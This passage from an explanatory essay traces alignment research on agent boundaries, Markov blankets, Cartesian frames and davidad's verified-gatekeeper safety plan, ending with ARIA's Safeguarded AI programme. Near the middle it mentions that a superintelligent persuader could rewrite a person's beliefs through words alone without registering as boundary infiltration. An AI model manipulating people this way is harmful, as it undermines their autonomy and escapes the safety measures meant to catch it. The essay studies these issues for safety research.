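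To see how the extraction works, suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to press it ten times and to commit beforehand to one of two goals, that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$, a good agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. With $k = 7$, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that 7 is the typical number of openings in ten tries, so the probability is about 0.7. The paper also proves that an optimal agent that only pursues immediate goals need not learn the transition probabilities.

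Both results resemble Wentworth's fourth condition, since the variety of tasks forces the agent to have a model. Wentworth's theorem shows that the regulator's memory holds the posterior, but only if that memory contains nothing superfluous. The academic results don't need this assumption, but they establish only that someone who observes enough of the agent's behavior can reconstruct a model. Wentworth's complaint about Conant and Ashby, that behaving like a system with a model is different from having one inside, therefore partly applies to the academic results too.

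Neither theorem builds on Wentworth's work on selection theorems or natural abstractions. Richens and Everitt use the mathematics of causal graphs, and *General agents contain world models* uses standard decision processes. The latter paper compares its result with Richens and Everitt's and with representation theorems by Leonard Savage and others, which fit a utility function and beliefs to an agent's choices. Wentworth's influence is clearer in other academic work on whether agents need a predictive internal state. That work credits him with the "selection-style" form of argument, acknowledging where the question came from, but uses none of his theorems.

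Use in the other direction is also hard to find. The 2025 generalisation of the regulator theorem appeared almost a year after Richens and Everitt's paper, but it extends Wentworth's version of the theorem rather than their result. Neither academic result supplies the missing link to natural abstractions. Richens and Everitt assume a list of variables, and the 2025 paper assumes a list of states, so an agent that satisfies their conditions must model the world in terms that someone else has already chosen.

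## Boundaries and frames, 2022 to 2024

The theorems about regulators and causal models assume that the agent is already separate from its environment. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch tried to define that separation in a way that would cover cell membranes, fences and national borders. He planned to apply the definition to eight problems in alignment, including how to confine an AI system and how to make one accept correction.

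### Critch's definition

Critch treats the whole world as a Markov chain. $W_t$ is the complete state of the world at time $t$, and the next state depends on the past only through $W_t$. He then splits each state into four parts:

- the *viscera* $V$, which are the inside of the system
- the *active boundary* $A$, the features of the boundary that the inside mostly controls
- the *passive boundary* $P$, the features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls
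- the *environment* $E$, which is everything else

For a person, $V$ might be the state of the brain, $A$ the state of the muscles and $P$ the state of the eyes and ears. The parts don't have to be regions of space, but the split must be a bijection, so each state of the world matches exactly one combination of states of the four parts, and vice versa.

Behind a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only through $P$, and the inside affects the environment only through $A$. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short of this with two conditional mutual informations:

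$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

$\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Mutual information is symmetric, so only the time subscripts show the direction of the leak. Infiltration relates the environment now to the inside a moment later, and exfiltration relates the inside now to the environment a moment later. Infiltration also includes the environment's direct effects on $A$. For example, if someone grabs another person's arm and swings it, the arm's movements carry information about the environment that didn't come through that person's senses.

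Suppose the environment contains a new fair bit at every step, independent of everything that came before. A faulty wire bypasses $P$ and copies the bit into $V$ one time in ten. Otherwise $V$ records a blank. $A$ and $P$ never change. Before we look at $V_{t+1}$, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about $E_t$. Nine times in ten we find a blank and still have 1 bit, and one time in ten we find the answer and have none. Our remaining uncertainty is 0.9 bits on average, so

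$$I(V_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t) = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1 \text{ bits}.$$

Every step gives the same value, so infiltration is 0.1 bits whether we take the average or the maximum. Exfiltration is 0 because nothing inside affects the outside. If the bit always went through $P$ first, infiltration would also be 0, even though every bit would reach $V$ one step later, because infiltration measures only the influence that bypasses the senses, not the environment's total influence on the inside.

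The result also depends on how the environment behaves. If the bit is 1 in 99% of cases, it has 0.08 bits of entropy, and the same wire gives 0.008 bits of infiltration. If the bit is always 1, infiltration is 0, and we could find the wire only by changing the bit ourselves and seeing whether $V$ changed. Critch describes the boundary as a causal separation, but his formulas give a nonzero value for a leak only if its source varies.

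Critch calls the result an approximate directed Markov blanket. Even when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, though, the boundary at one moment may not be a Markov blanket at that moment. Suppose a person reads a random bit written on a wall and then shuts their eyes. The bit entered through $P$, so there was no infiltration. The person's memory and the wall now both contain the bit, and the state of the closed eyes doesn't screen off one from the other. We would also need to know what the eyes saw earlier. In the causal diagram, the whole history of the boundary screens off the inside from the outside, provided they started out independent.

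The final part of the definition is a *decision rule*, which takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and returns probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. It does not take $E$ as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. Critch scores a rule by how well it predicts what the system does, regardless of whether the decisions are good. One score he suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much worse a forecaster does with the wrong probabilities than with the true ones.

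With this score, the smallest error that any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. Take the faulty wire again. The best rule predicts a blank with probability 90% and each value of the bit with probability 5%. If the environment's bit is 1, the true probabilities are 90% for a blank and 10% for a 1, so the error is

$$0.1 \times \log_2 \frac{0.10}{0.05} = 0.1 \text{ bits}.$$

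Critch needs only a weaker statement, that zero error implies zero infiltration.

On this account, a living system acts in ways that keep its decision rule accurate. For example, the rule "fly toward every light" can describe a moth well until the moth flies into a candle and dies, after which no decision rule describes it. If a rule fits a system well for a long time, the system's choices can't have destroyed the system during that time. A corresponding rule for the environment predicts $P$ and $E$ without access to $V$. If that rule continues to fit, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to survive there, which Critch compares to having a niche.

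This definition is very broad. A stone seems to satisfy it, since it follows the rule "stay as you are" and lasts a long time by doing so. Critch leaves open which decision rules to allow, so anyone who wants to exclude stones has to do so by restricting the rules.

The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two paramecia called Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch speculates that one could prove a theorem that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. He reasons that mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, so different systems can agree on a norm stated in those terms more easily than on one another's particular tastes.

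### What Critch says about frames and Wentworth

At the end of the post, Critch says his formalism is much like a time-extended Cartesian frame in which he has divided Garrabrant's "agent" into viscera and boundary. This is only a comparison, because he builds all of his definitions from Markov chains, mutual information and Pearl's causal diagrams rather than Cartesian frames.

Garrabrant's results don't automatically carry over to Critch's model, despite the resemblance. Suppose we turn a single moment of Critch's world into a frame, with the possible states of $(V, A, P)$ as the agent's options and the possible states of $E$ as the environment's. In Garrabrant's sense, an agent observes rain only if it can combine any two of its options, following one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Here each option is one fixed state of the agent, so it can't match two different states depending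 on the weather. An agent with more than one option therefore observes only what is true in every world or in none, even though Critch interprets $P$ as its perceptions.

We get closer by treating whole decision rules as the agent's options. Each of the environment's options is then its own rules together with a starting state. If nothing is random, each pairing of an agent option with an environment option produces one history of the world. This gives a frame over histories, which is presumably what Critch means by "time-extended", though he doesn't construct it or apply any theorem about frames to it.

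The reference to natural abstractions is less substantial. Critch mentions that many people have stressed the importance of Markov blankets, including John Wentworth, whom he has seen present the idea at several AI safety meetings. He adds that decision theory also needs the split into active and passive parts. The mention of Wentworth is a courtesy, since nothing in the post depends on it.

The closest match to Critch's work is active inference, a theory from outside these programs. In it, the neuroscientist Karl Friston describes living things as systems that maintain a Markov blanket and act to minimise surprise. After finishing his second draft, Critch found a diagram nearly identical to his own in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He welcomed the convergence but rejected the assumption that organisms minimise anything. He argues that many organisms settle for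 what is good enough, and that they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

### Parts and factors

Garrabrant replied in a comment on Critch's post and in his own post, *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022). He had written his post a month earlier, in response to a draft in which the split into active and passive parts wasn't yet central.

He distinguishes two ways of separating an agent from the world. Suppose the world consists of a set $R$ of objects, such as atoms or cells in the Game of Life, and each object can be in several states. A state of the world assigns a state to every object, so the set $S$ of world states is a product with one factor for each object. We can pick out an agent by dividing the *objects* into those inside it and those outside it:

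$$R = a \sqcup e,$$

where $\sqcup$ means that $a$ and $e$ together make up $R$ and don't overlap. Or we can factor the *states* into the agent's and the environment's:

$$S = A \times E.$$

In his post, Garrabrant calls the first a boundary and the second a frame. His $A$ is the whole state of the agent, whereas Critch's $A$ is only the active boundary.

Every boundary gives a frame, because once we have divided the objects, a state of the world is a state of the inside objects together with a state of the outside objects. But not every frame comes from a boundary, as the four cards from earlier show. In binary, 0 to 3 are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and we can treat the two digits as the objects. There is only one way to separate two objects, and it gives a frame with size (the first digit) as one factor and parity (the second digit) as the other. The cards have two other factorizations into two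 factors, namely size with outer-or-inner and parity with outer-or-inner. A card is outer when its digits match, which depends on both digits, so no boundary between the objects produces either factorization.

Garrabrant usually prefers frames because the world doesn't come already divided into objects. Physics provides something close to that division for an animal or a country, but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or even for an animal whose environment contains predictions of its behavior. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He also argues that anyone who starts from a list of objects has already done half the work of finding boundaries, though he admits this argument is weaker than it sounds.

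In the same passage, Garrabrant says that finite factored sets were largely an attempt to discover the one true factorization underlying the world, and that in the past year he has come to think it won't be that simple. We may need to reason with several frames that have no common refinement. With the cards, for example, someone might need both the factorization into size and parity and the one into size and outer-or-inner. A set of four elements can't have more than two nontrivial factors, so there is no finer factorization from which we could recover both by grouping factors. The fundamental theorem still holds for each factorization, but Garrabrant gave up the hope that one of them would be privileged. He doesn't attribute this change of mind to Critch, so it isn't a correction from the boundaries program.

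Critch's boundaries are *thick*, meaning that there is something between the inside and the outside. To represent this, Garrabrant lets the inside and the outside overlap, and calls the overlap the boundary. Consider three cells in a row, each 0 or 1. The inside is cells 1 and 2, the outside is cells 2 and 3, and the boundary is cell 2. The inside has four states and so does the outside, but the world has only eight states rather than sixteen, because the two must agree about cell 2. We can count them by taking each state $b$ of the boundary in turn:

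$$S = \bigsqcup_{b} (A_b \times E_b), \qquad 2 \times (2 \times 2) = 8,$$

where $A_b$ and $E_b$ are the states of the inside and the outside that agree with $b$. Once we fix the boundary, the inside and the outside vary freely.

Garrabrant therefore restates a thick boundary as conditional orthogonality. If the three cells are the factors, the history of the inside is {1, 2} and the history of the outside is {2, 3}, so they share a factor. Given the state of cell 2, the histories shrink to {1} and {3}, which share no factor, so the inside and the outside are orthogonal given the boundary.

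Garrabrant's restatement is the closest thing in this exchange to a borrowed result. It defines the central object of the boundaries program using the central relation of factored sets, and we couldn't state it without that relation. But Garrabrant was applying his own theory, and he warns that he uses it only roughly. Critch's definition uses mutual information and doesn't need the relation.

The two definitions also give different results for the person who read the wall and then shut their eyes. The boundary is perfect by Critch's formulas, but the current state of the eyes isn't a thick boundary by Garrabrant's definition, because the person and the wall still share one bit of information. Garrabrant seems to have had such cases in mind, since he suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary.

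### Names, time and direction

Critch answered that he wanted to keep the word "boundary" for factorizations too, because social boundaries can be Markov blankets in some abstract space without following any division of the world into particles. He proposed using "part" and "partition" for dividing objects, and "factor" and "factorization" for dividing states. A *boundary part* would be the middle term of $v \sqcup b \sqcup e$, and a *boundary factor* would be the middle term of $V \times B \times E$. Garrabrant agreed completely. Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", but Garrabrant declined because he saw little benefit and cared more about developing factored sets than frames.

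They therefore agreed on vocabulary but had a deeper disagreement about time. Garrabrant called Part 3a his favorite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, and especially credited the direction of its arrows. He had been thinking of boundaries in terms of screening off, which is symmetric, since if $B$ screens off $V$ from $E$, it also screens off $E$ from $V$. He wrote that he already knew this was a mistake, but that Critch's post showed him how important the mistake was. Factored sets could not express which direction information flows, and he added a comment to his own post saying that he had not taken this defect seriously enough in it.

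Critch can express direction because he assigns times to his variables. Garrabrant couldn't simply copy this. He dislikes models in which an agent persists along a predefined timeline, and says he has avoided them in nearly all his thinking since 2016. In factored sets, he derives time from the factors. He thinks deriving time is especially important for boundaries, because both time and boundaries are mostly about screening off. But he concedes this isn't very practical advice, and that a useful result about boundaries with a simple notion of time is better than no result.

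This is close to a correction, since another researcher's definition led Garrabrant to say publicly that his own theory lacked something. It isn't quite one because he had already recognised the problem, and he didn't withdraw a theorem or revise a definition as a result.

They also disagreed about the split between $A$ and $P$. Garrabrant suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that carries all the information flowing in. The two might overlap. Critch replied that one could keep them apart by assigning each feature to the inside or the outside, whichever controls it more. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result, would measure how much each controls the feature. Garrabrant found this interesting but too approximate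 for his taste. He thought some features of a boundary would be controlled by both the inside and the outside, and others by neither.

A commenter asked whether there was any reason Critch's definition wouldn't be fully compatible with factored sets. The two are nearly compatible at a single moment, since the four parts $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ are factors in Garrabrant's sense if each has at least two possible states. But a probability distribution on a factored set must make the factors independent, and a person who remembers what is written on a wall isn't independent of the wall. To represent that person, we would need other factors, such as the starting state and the random events at each later step. The parts of the boundary would then be variables we compute from those factors. Nobody in the discussion carried out this construction, which might have become a translation theorem.

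### Can a blanket follow an agent that moves?

In September 2023 Chris Lakin, who collects and promotes work on boundaries, published *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter account of Critch's idea. While preparing it he talked to Abram Demski, who thought Markov blankets were the wrong tool. Lakin summarised the conversation in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which was originally a section of the *Formalizing* post.

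The example is a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it hears or sees. In a model with one node for each small region of space at each moment, a blanket is a set of nodes that separates the rest of the network into an inside and an outside. We have to choose the blanket's nodes before we know which way the grasshopper will hop. If we enclose both landing places, one will contain only air, and if we enclose neither, we lose the grasshopper as soon as it jumps. So no fixed set of nodes contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else.

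Demski published the general argument in November 2023 as *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. The argument applies to any agent whose path depends on events, which includes nearly everything we would call an agent. Demski anticipated the reply that we can draw the blanket once we see where the agent goes. He wrote that a blanket is a fact about the probabilities in a model and doesn't change when we learn the values of variables. If we knew all the values, every set of nodes would be a blanket, because we can't learn anything more about one known value from another.

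The only solution he saw was to build a model with a node for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is. But anyone who can build that model already knows where the agent is, so they don't need a Markov blanket to find it.

Wentworth had already responded to the criticism in a comment on Lakin's post, and he made the same point to Demski. He said the criticism applies only to *structural* blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a network in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, and it need not be a node. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin is a valid variable, even though it depends on one region of space if the grasshopper hops left and another if it hops right.

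Demski accepted this, marked the post "no longer endorsed", and directed readers to Wentworth's comment. He later narrowed the retraction. He added "Unless they're non-causal" to the title and explained in a note that he had wrongly assumed a blanket would have to fit neatly with a causal model. This leaves the weaker claim that a blanket made of nodes in a causal graph of physical space can't follow a moving agent.

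This is a correction, and the original claim, the revised claim and the comment that caused the change are all on record. It also connects people from different programs, but Wentworth's objection relies on the textbook definition of conditional independence, not on any theorem about abstractions. Garrabrant had made a similar point a year earlier in his comment on Critch's post, where he wanted to treat the viscera, boundary and environment as features of the world rather than sets of nodes. Wentworth's comment doesn't refer to Garrabrant's.

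After winning, Wentworth gave the counterargument he had expected from Demski. He argued that if we don't know where the agent will be, we don't know which variable is the blanket either, so the simple version of the theory still doesn't explain where the agent is. Demski rejected this, even though it supported his own position. He said that we can define a variable such as skin temperature without knowing where the skin is, and that learning the variable belongs to a blanket doesn't tell us where the skin is either.

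### What the answer gives up

Demski and Eisenstat still thought the broader definition had a drawback, because it doesn't identify inputs and outputs. When a blanket is a cut through a causal graph, some arrows cross it inward and others outward, so we can tell the inputs from the outputs, but an arbitrary variable has no arrows. Such a variable may also have little to do with causes. In the earlier example of a room with two thermometers, a written note of the temperature almost completely screens off one thermometer from the other, but changing the note wouldn't change either reading. Demski had aimed his post mainly at Critch, who needs inputs and outputs because he wants the boundary to have perceptions and actions.

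Eisenstat's argument doesn't rule out Critch's own definition. Critch computes $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ from the complete state of the world, using functions that can be as complicated as necessary, so his boundary was never restricted to a fixed set of places. The time subscripts also give his definition some sense of direction.

It is less clear what it would mean to intervene on his variables. Because the split is a bijection, we can formally change $A$, hold $V$, $P$ and $E$ fixed, and find the one state of the world that results, but that state may be absurd. Suppose we describe the environment relative to the grasshopper, with entries like "a leaf two inches to its left", and count the grasshopper's position as part of $A$. If we change the position and leave the environment's entries alone, every leaf in the field has to move too. A definition of action should exclude such interventions,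 but neither infiltration nor exfiltration does.

One commenter on Demski's post suggested fixing this by looking for a second, higher-level causal model whose variables are functions of the physical ones and whose interventions match physical interventions. The grasshopper's legs could then count as a cause wherever the grasshopper was. This would restore what is lost in Wentworth's answer, but it remained a suggestion.

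### What later work kept

Lakin's account is simpler than Critch's. It keeps infiltration and exfiltration, and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. It omits the decision rule and merges $A$ and $P$ into a single boundary, although Lakin notes that a more thorough version would have kept them apart. In Lakin's diagram, the environment may act on any part of the boundary, so grabbing someone's arm and swinging it about counts as ordinary contact, whereas in Critch's formula it adds to infiltration. Without the decision rule, one also cannot distinguish Alex's welcome crossing of Bailey's membrane from an unwelcome one.

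Lakin interprets exfiltration as a loss of privacy and points readers to a passage in *Boundaries vs Frames* where Garrabrant describes boundaries as a way to protect free will (the outside doesn't control the inside) and privacy (information stays in). Lakin's definition comes from Critch's formulas, not from this passage. Lakin removed a section about Demski's criticism after Demski changed his mind. That section had also recorded Demski's view that neither Cartesian frames nor finite factored sets solved the problem of moving agents, and noted that three other alignment researchers disagreed with him a lot.

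Lakin later adopted the word "membranes". *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* still uses a Markov blanket and uses infiltration to measure whether something has pierced a membrane. Tracking exfiltration is now optional, though it "may also be useful".

A commenter on Lakin's account raised what may be the most serious objection to using infiltration this way. Knowing that an attacker can reach us only through our senses doesn't help much if the attacker is good enough at exploiting them. A superintelligent persuader could use words alone to change everything a person believes, and infiltration would still be zero because the words would enter through the ears. The example of the bit that passes through $P$ has the same structure. Critch's decision rule doesn't clearly help either, because a person who believes a lie may still be following their own rule. Lakin agreed and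 hoped to address the objection in later work.

The people in this dispute also met in person. Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Lakin attended a Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in February 2024, according to a newsletter post that discusses *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* So did David Dalrymple, whose safety proposal uses boundaries in its specification. A Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed. In a retrospective on it, Evan Miyazono estimated that about 40% of attendees came from applied category theory and another 40% from artificial life. He was still looking for people and funding for work on the open problems.

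The most concrete later attempt is Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a program that searches for agents in unlabeled data. It groups variables that share a lot of mutual information and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small error $\varepsilon$. It then sorts the variables into sensory, active, internal and external, the same four-way split as Critch's. To handle moving agents, Zarncke proposes blankets made of quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, and links to the earlier discussion of the problem. He suggests a machine-learning method that might find them, but so far he has tested the program only on simulations of very simple agents.

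The results depend heavily on the definition. Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into a single agent. Solar panels in different places also counted as one agent because they responded to the sun in the same way.

Zarncke refers to the discussion of boundaries on LessWrong, but he takes his test from Friston's side, specifically from a 2018 paper by Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others. In Critch's letters, it requires that

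$$P(V_{t+1}, E_{t+1} \mid V_t, A_t, P_t) = P(V_{t+1} \mid V_t, A_t, P_t)\; P(E_{t+1} \mid V_t, A_t, P_t).$$

Zarncke's test compares the next inside with the next outside, whereas Critch compares the next inside with the *current* outside. In the faulty wire example, the environment draws a new bit at every step, so the bit that leaked into $V_{t+1}$ is unrelated to the one in $E_{t+1}$. The system therefore passes Zarncke's test with no error, even though its infiltration is 0.1 bits.

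## A safety proposal that drew on three programs, 2022 to 2026

David Dalrymple came to the boundaries workshop with a use for the definition in mind. Since December 2022 he had been developing a plan for safe AI under his forum name, davidad, and the plan mentions infra-Bayesianism, boundaries and natural abstractions. He wanted to use ideas from these programs rather than extend the programs themselves, but a design like his can depend on a borrowed definition as much as a proof can.

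### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad separates modelling the world from planning, and planning from acting. People and AI systems first write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, and people specify what must not happen in it. Other AI systems then search for a policy that does well in the model. The policy runs only after a checking algorithm has verified that it meets these conditions, and only for a limited time. AI systems can help search for a proof that it does, because bad help slows the search but can't make a false proof pass the check.

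The plan assumes that people can understand the world model as well as they understand existing science. It also assumes that some list of conditions on the model's *trajectories*, or possible histories, is enough to make human survival likely. Davidad wanted to get through the period in which AI could cause a catastrophe and leave harder questions, such as how to capture everything people value, for later.

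A commenter illustrated the idea with a policy that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, and has no other large effect. The proof would have to show that the policy very probably does this in every model within a convex set. The set must be broad enough to include a model that reveals the hidden danger in a dangerous policy, but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter thought the proposal depended heavily on the assumption that such a set exists, and that if the assumption was sound, there should be a far smaller example of it.

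### Which part of infra-Bayesianism he needed

Davidad calls the world model infra-Bayesian, but he explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets, an idea he says people have rediscovered many times. He lists Choquet, Dempster and Shafer, Williams, and Kosoy and Appel among its discoverers. Kosoy and Appel call the same objects "crisp infradistributions".

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a longer explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, followed in April 2023. According to Kolly and Segerie, the credal sets belong in the model's transition rule, which gives a set of probability distributions over the next state instead of the usual single distribution. The policy uses ordinary probabilities.

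Suppose engineers have two rival models of a power grid and will approve a new controller only if its probability of causing a blackout is at most 1%. The first model puts that probability at 0.5%, and the second puts it at 2%. If the engineers are 90% confident in the first model, they calculate an overall risk of 0.65% and approve the controller. If they instead use a credal set containing both models, they judge the controller by the worst case, 2%, and reject it. Kolly and Segerie value this approach because nobody has to assign a probability to each competing theory, or to a market crash unlike any before it.

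Such a model must also chain its steps. If the chance of a blackout is between 1% and 2% each day, the chance over two days is between 1.99% and 3.96%. Category theorists call a general rule for chaining steps like this a *monad*. Davidad argues that convex sets of distributions provide the canonical monad for combining chance with choices whose probabilities are unknown.

None of this uses the offsets that Kosoy and Appel added to credal sets, which stop an agent from abandoning a good plan when new evidence arrives, as in the urn example. Davidad's checker avoids this problem because it evaluates a whole policy before anyone deploys it. The problem could arise in his "infra-Bayesian form of sensor fusion", which would combine readings from many instruments, but he gives no updating rule for it.

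Davidad also sets aside infra-Bayesian physicalism, although he thinks a full solution to alignment may need something like it. A physicalist agent cares about which computations the universe is running, wherever they are, and it reasons about itself as one of them. He expects policies built this way to fail conservative safety conditions, because nothing limits the scope of their goals and they are aware of their own situation. He thinks specifying by hand where the agent ends and how its observations relate to the physical world would probably take less work. For a stopgap system, he would rather keep the agent outside the world it models.

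Davidad's design depends on a definition that is older than infra-Bayesianism. Deleting Kosoy and Appel from the footnote would not change the world model.

The program also had little software. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation, and they reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the original sequence of posts. They suggested starting with a toy infra-Bayesian version of the video game *Super Mario*. Even the 2026 proof of concept by Aryal and colleagues couldn't handle that game, because the game's state changes.

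### Boundaries as a safety condition

In davidad's plan, each safety condition is a trajectory feature whose value is at most 0. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can find and understand a set of features such that keeping them all near 0 makes human survival likely. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

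Davidad wrote that he was optimistic largely because of Critch and Garrabrant's recent progress on boundaries. *Safety first*, a later post that collects his statements on the subject, reproduces his description of the property $Q$ he is looking for:

$$\text{everything humanity would endorse on reflection} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}.$$

At this stage boundaries were one candidate for $Q$, and the rest of the plan would work with any other candidate. By April 2023 davidad was proposing to express most of the conditions as violations of Markov blankets. With this choice, the system could protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross the blanket from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside it. When Lakin wrote up the idea in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, davidad called it his "current best hope for deontic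 sufficiency".

davidad planned to borrow Critch's definition of infiltration and apply it to single trajectories. But infiltration is a mutual information, which requires a probability distribution over many possible histories, and a single trajectory doesn't have one. Infiltration could instead be a feature of the policy, but then it works poorly with credal sets.

Suppose that in a single step of the faulty wire example, the world model leaves the probability of the environment's bit completely open. Infiltration is 0 if the bit is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, but it is 0.1 bits if the bit is fair, which the credal set also allows. When a condition limits the probability of harm, checking the corners of a credal set is enough, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. That check isn't enough for infiltration, because a distribution between the corners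 can be unsafe even when every corner looks safe. Anyone who wanted to combine the two ideas would have to solve this problem first.

Davidad also criticized the mathematics, which he credited to Critch. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue with Lakin from February 2024, he called its single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and said he would prefer a partial order that records only which events can cause which. Garrabrant's approach to time seemed to him better still, though harder to work out. Lakin replied that he didn't follow this in detail and wasn't inclined to pursue it just then, so the exchange didn't lead to a correction.

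They also discussed surgery, where a patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumor, but a system that protected boundaries too strictly would prevent the operation. Davidad thought Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", which would let people consent to such crossings, was strictly better than his own version, but he couldn't see how to supply the mathematical details. Critch's decision rule, which distinguishes welcome crossings from unwelcome ones, was already a step in this direction.

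Davidad's ultimate goal was to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. An AI might predict people so well that it stopped treating them as players in a game, but boundaries could identify them so that the game still included them.

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place a few days later, on 10–12 February. The writer Scott Alexander's grants program also gave $40,000 for boundaries projects and workshops, according to the newsletter version of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* In a workshop retrospective, Evan Miyazono proposed reserving "membrane" for whatever separates an agent's body from its environment. He suggested "viability regimes" for some of the other things people called boundaries, which were ranges of conditions in which an agent does well.

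One participant left the mathematical workshop in April more impressed by a different formalism, David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory, which is a general account of how systems fit together. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) recommends it as the natural formalism for boundaries. Dalrymple was already citing Myers's work as a way to build large models out of small ones.

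### A hope about compact specifications

Davidad uses natural abstractions much more loosely. He lists research on them as relevant to making a world model that people can understand, and he calls boundaries a natural abstraction. His most specific claim is that natural abstractions could make the best formal specifications "shockingly compact". He is responding to the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so they would have little reason to trust one that is supposed to protect humanity. He also hopes for help from AI assistants and from code review, which already works for Google's billions of lines of code.

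None of Wentworth's theorems supported the claim about compactness. The telephone theorem describes the information that survives over a long distance, but doesn't limit how much of it there is. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this objection three months after davidad's post, and Wentworth conceded it. Davidad hadn't cited the theorem, so he had nothing to withdraw. Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encoding matters here too, because a specification could be very short and still be impossible for a person to read. Davidad took from this program a hope that he could have held without its mathematics.

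### The thesis of 2024

Dalrymple then became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. His programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), set out a programme to build AI "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper would let an AI system run something like an electricity grid only after checking a proof that the risk was below a stated limit. He added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely superseded it.

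Dalrymple kept the credal sets but stopped calling them infra-Bayesian. In the thesis, he asks for a framework that covers "Bayesian" and "Knightian" uncertainty within one monad, and he lists three candidates in a footnote. One is from a 2021 paper by the computer scientists Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli. Another is the ordinary convex set of distributions. The third is Kosoy and Appel's "homogeneous ultracontribution", which comes from their post on physicalism, an approach Dalrymple had rejected as a basis for the design.

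Kosoy and Appel use a closed convex set of *subprobability* distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability can represent the chance that a process never finishes. If the set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution made by lowering any of its probabilities. Suppose a controller keeps the lights on with probability 0.99 and causes a blackout with probability 0.01. The set also contains the distribution with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, where 0.09 is missing. The largest possible chance of a blackout is still 0.01, so these sets can support an upper limit on harm.

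Dalrymple writes that Mio and colleagues had independently found much the same structure, and he asks whether someone could unify the two. This is a comparison under the deletion test. The question matters more, because a precise answer could be a translation theorem between infra-Bayesianism and a branch of academic computer science.

Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, noted a practical problem with these monads: the order of two unrelated steps can matter. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, and an unknown process picks heads or tails. If the toss comes first, the pick may depend on it, so the chance that they match could be anything from 0 to 1. If the pick comes first, the chance is exactly 1/2. Swapping two lines of code that seem independent would therefore change the guarantee. The participants asked whether a variant could avoid this.

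Boundaries don't appear in the thesis's example of a safety specification, which limits the harm an AI system causes relative to doing nothing:

$$P\big(\text{someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

The comparison holds everything unknown fixed and changes only what the AI does. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely scenarios. Someone gets hurt in 50 of them if the AI does nothing and in 20 if it acts, but in 12 of those 20, at least one victim would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. The probability is then 12 in 100,000, or $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, so the AI fails the test even though people get hurt in fewer scenarios when it acts.

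The formula's term "harm" has to be defined in the modelling language. A boundary violation could be one definition, but Dalrymple doesn't propose it in the thesis. None of the thesis's 58 references is by Critch, Garrabrant or Wentworth. He was still interested in boundaries at the time, since the first version of the thesis appeared in the same month as his dialogue with Lakin and the conceptual workshop.

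### Funded work in 2026

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Nora Ammann as programme director and Dalrymple as a technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann explained in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning area, moved that area's £18 million toward mathematical tools, and chose cybersecurity as the first application.

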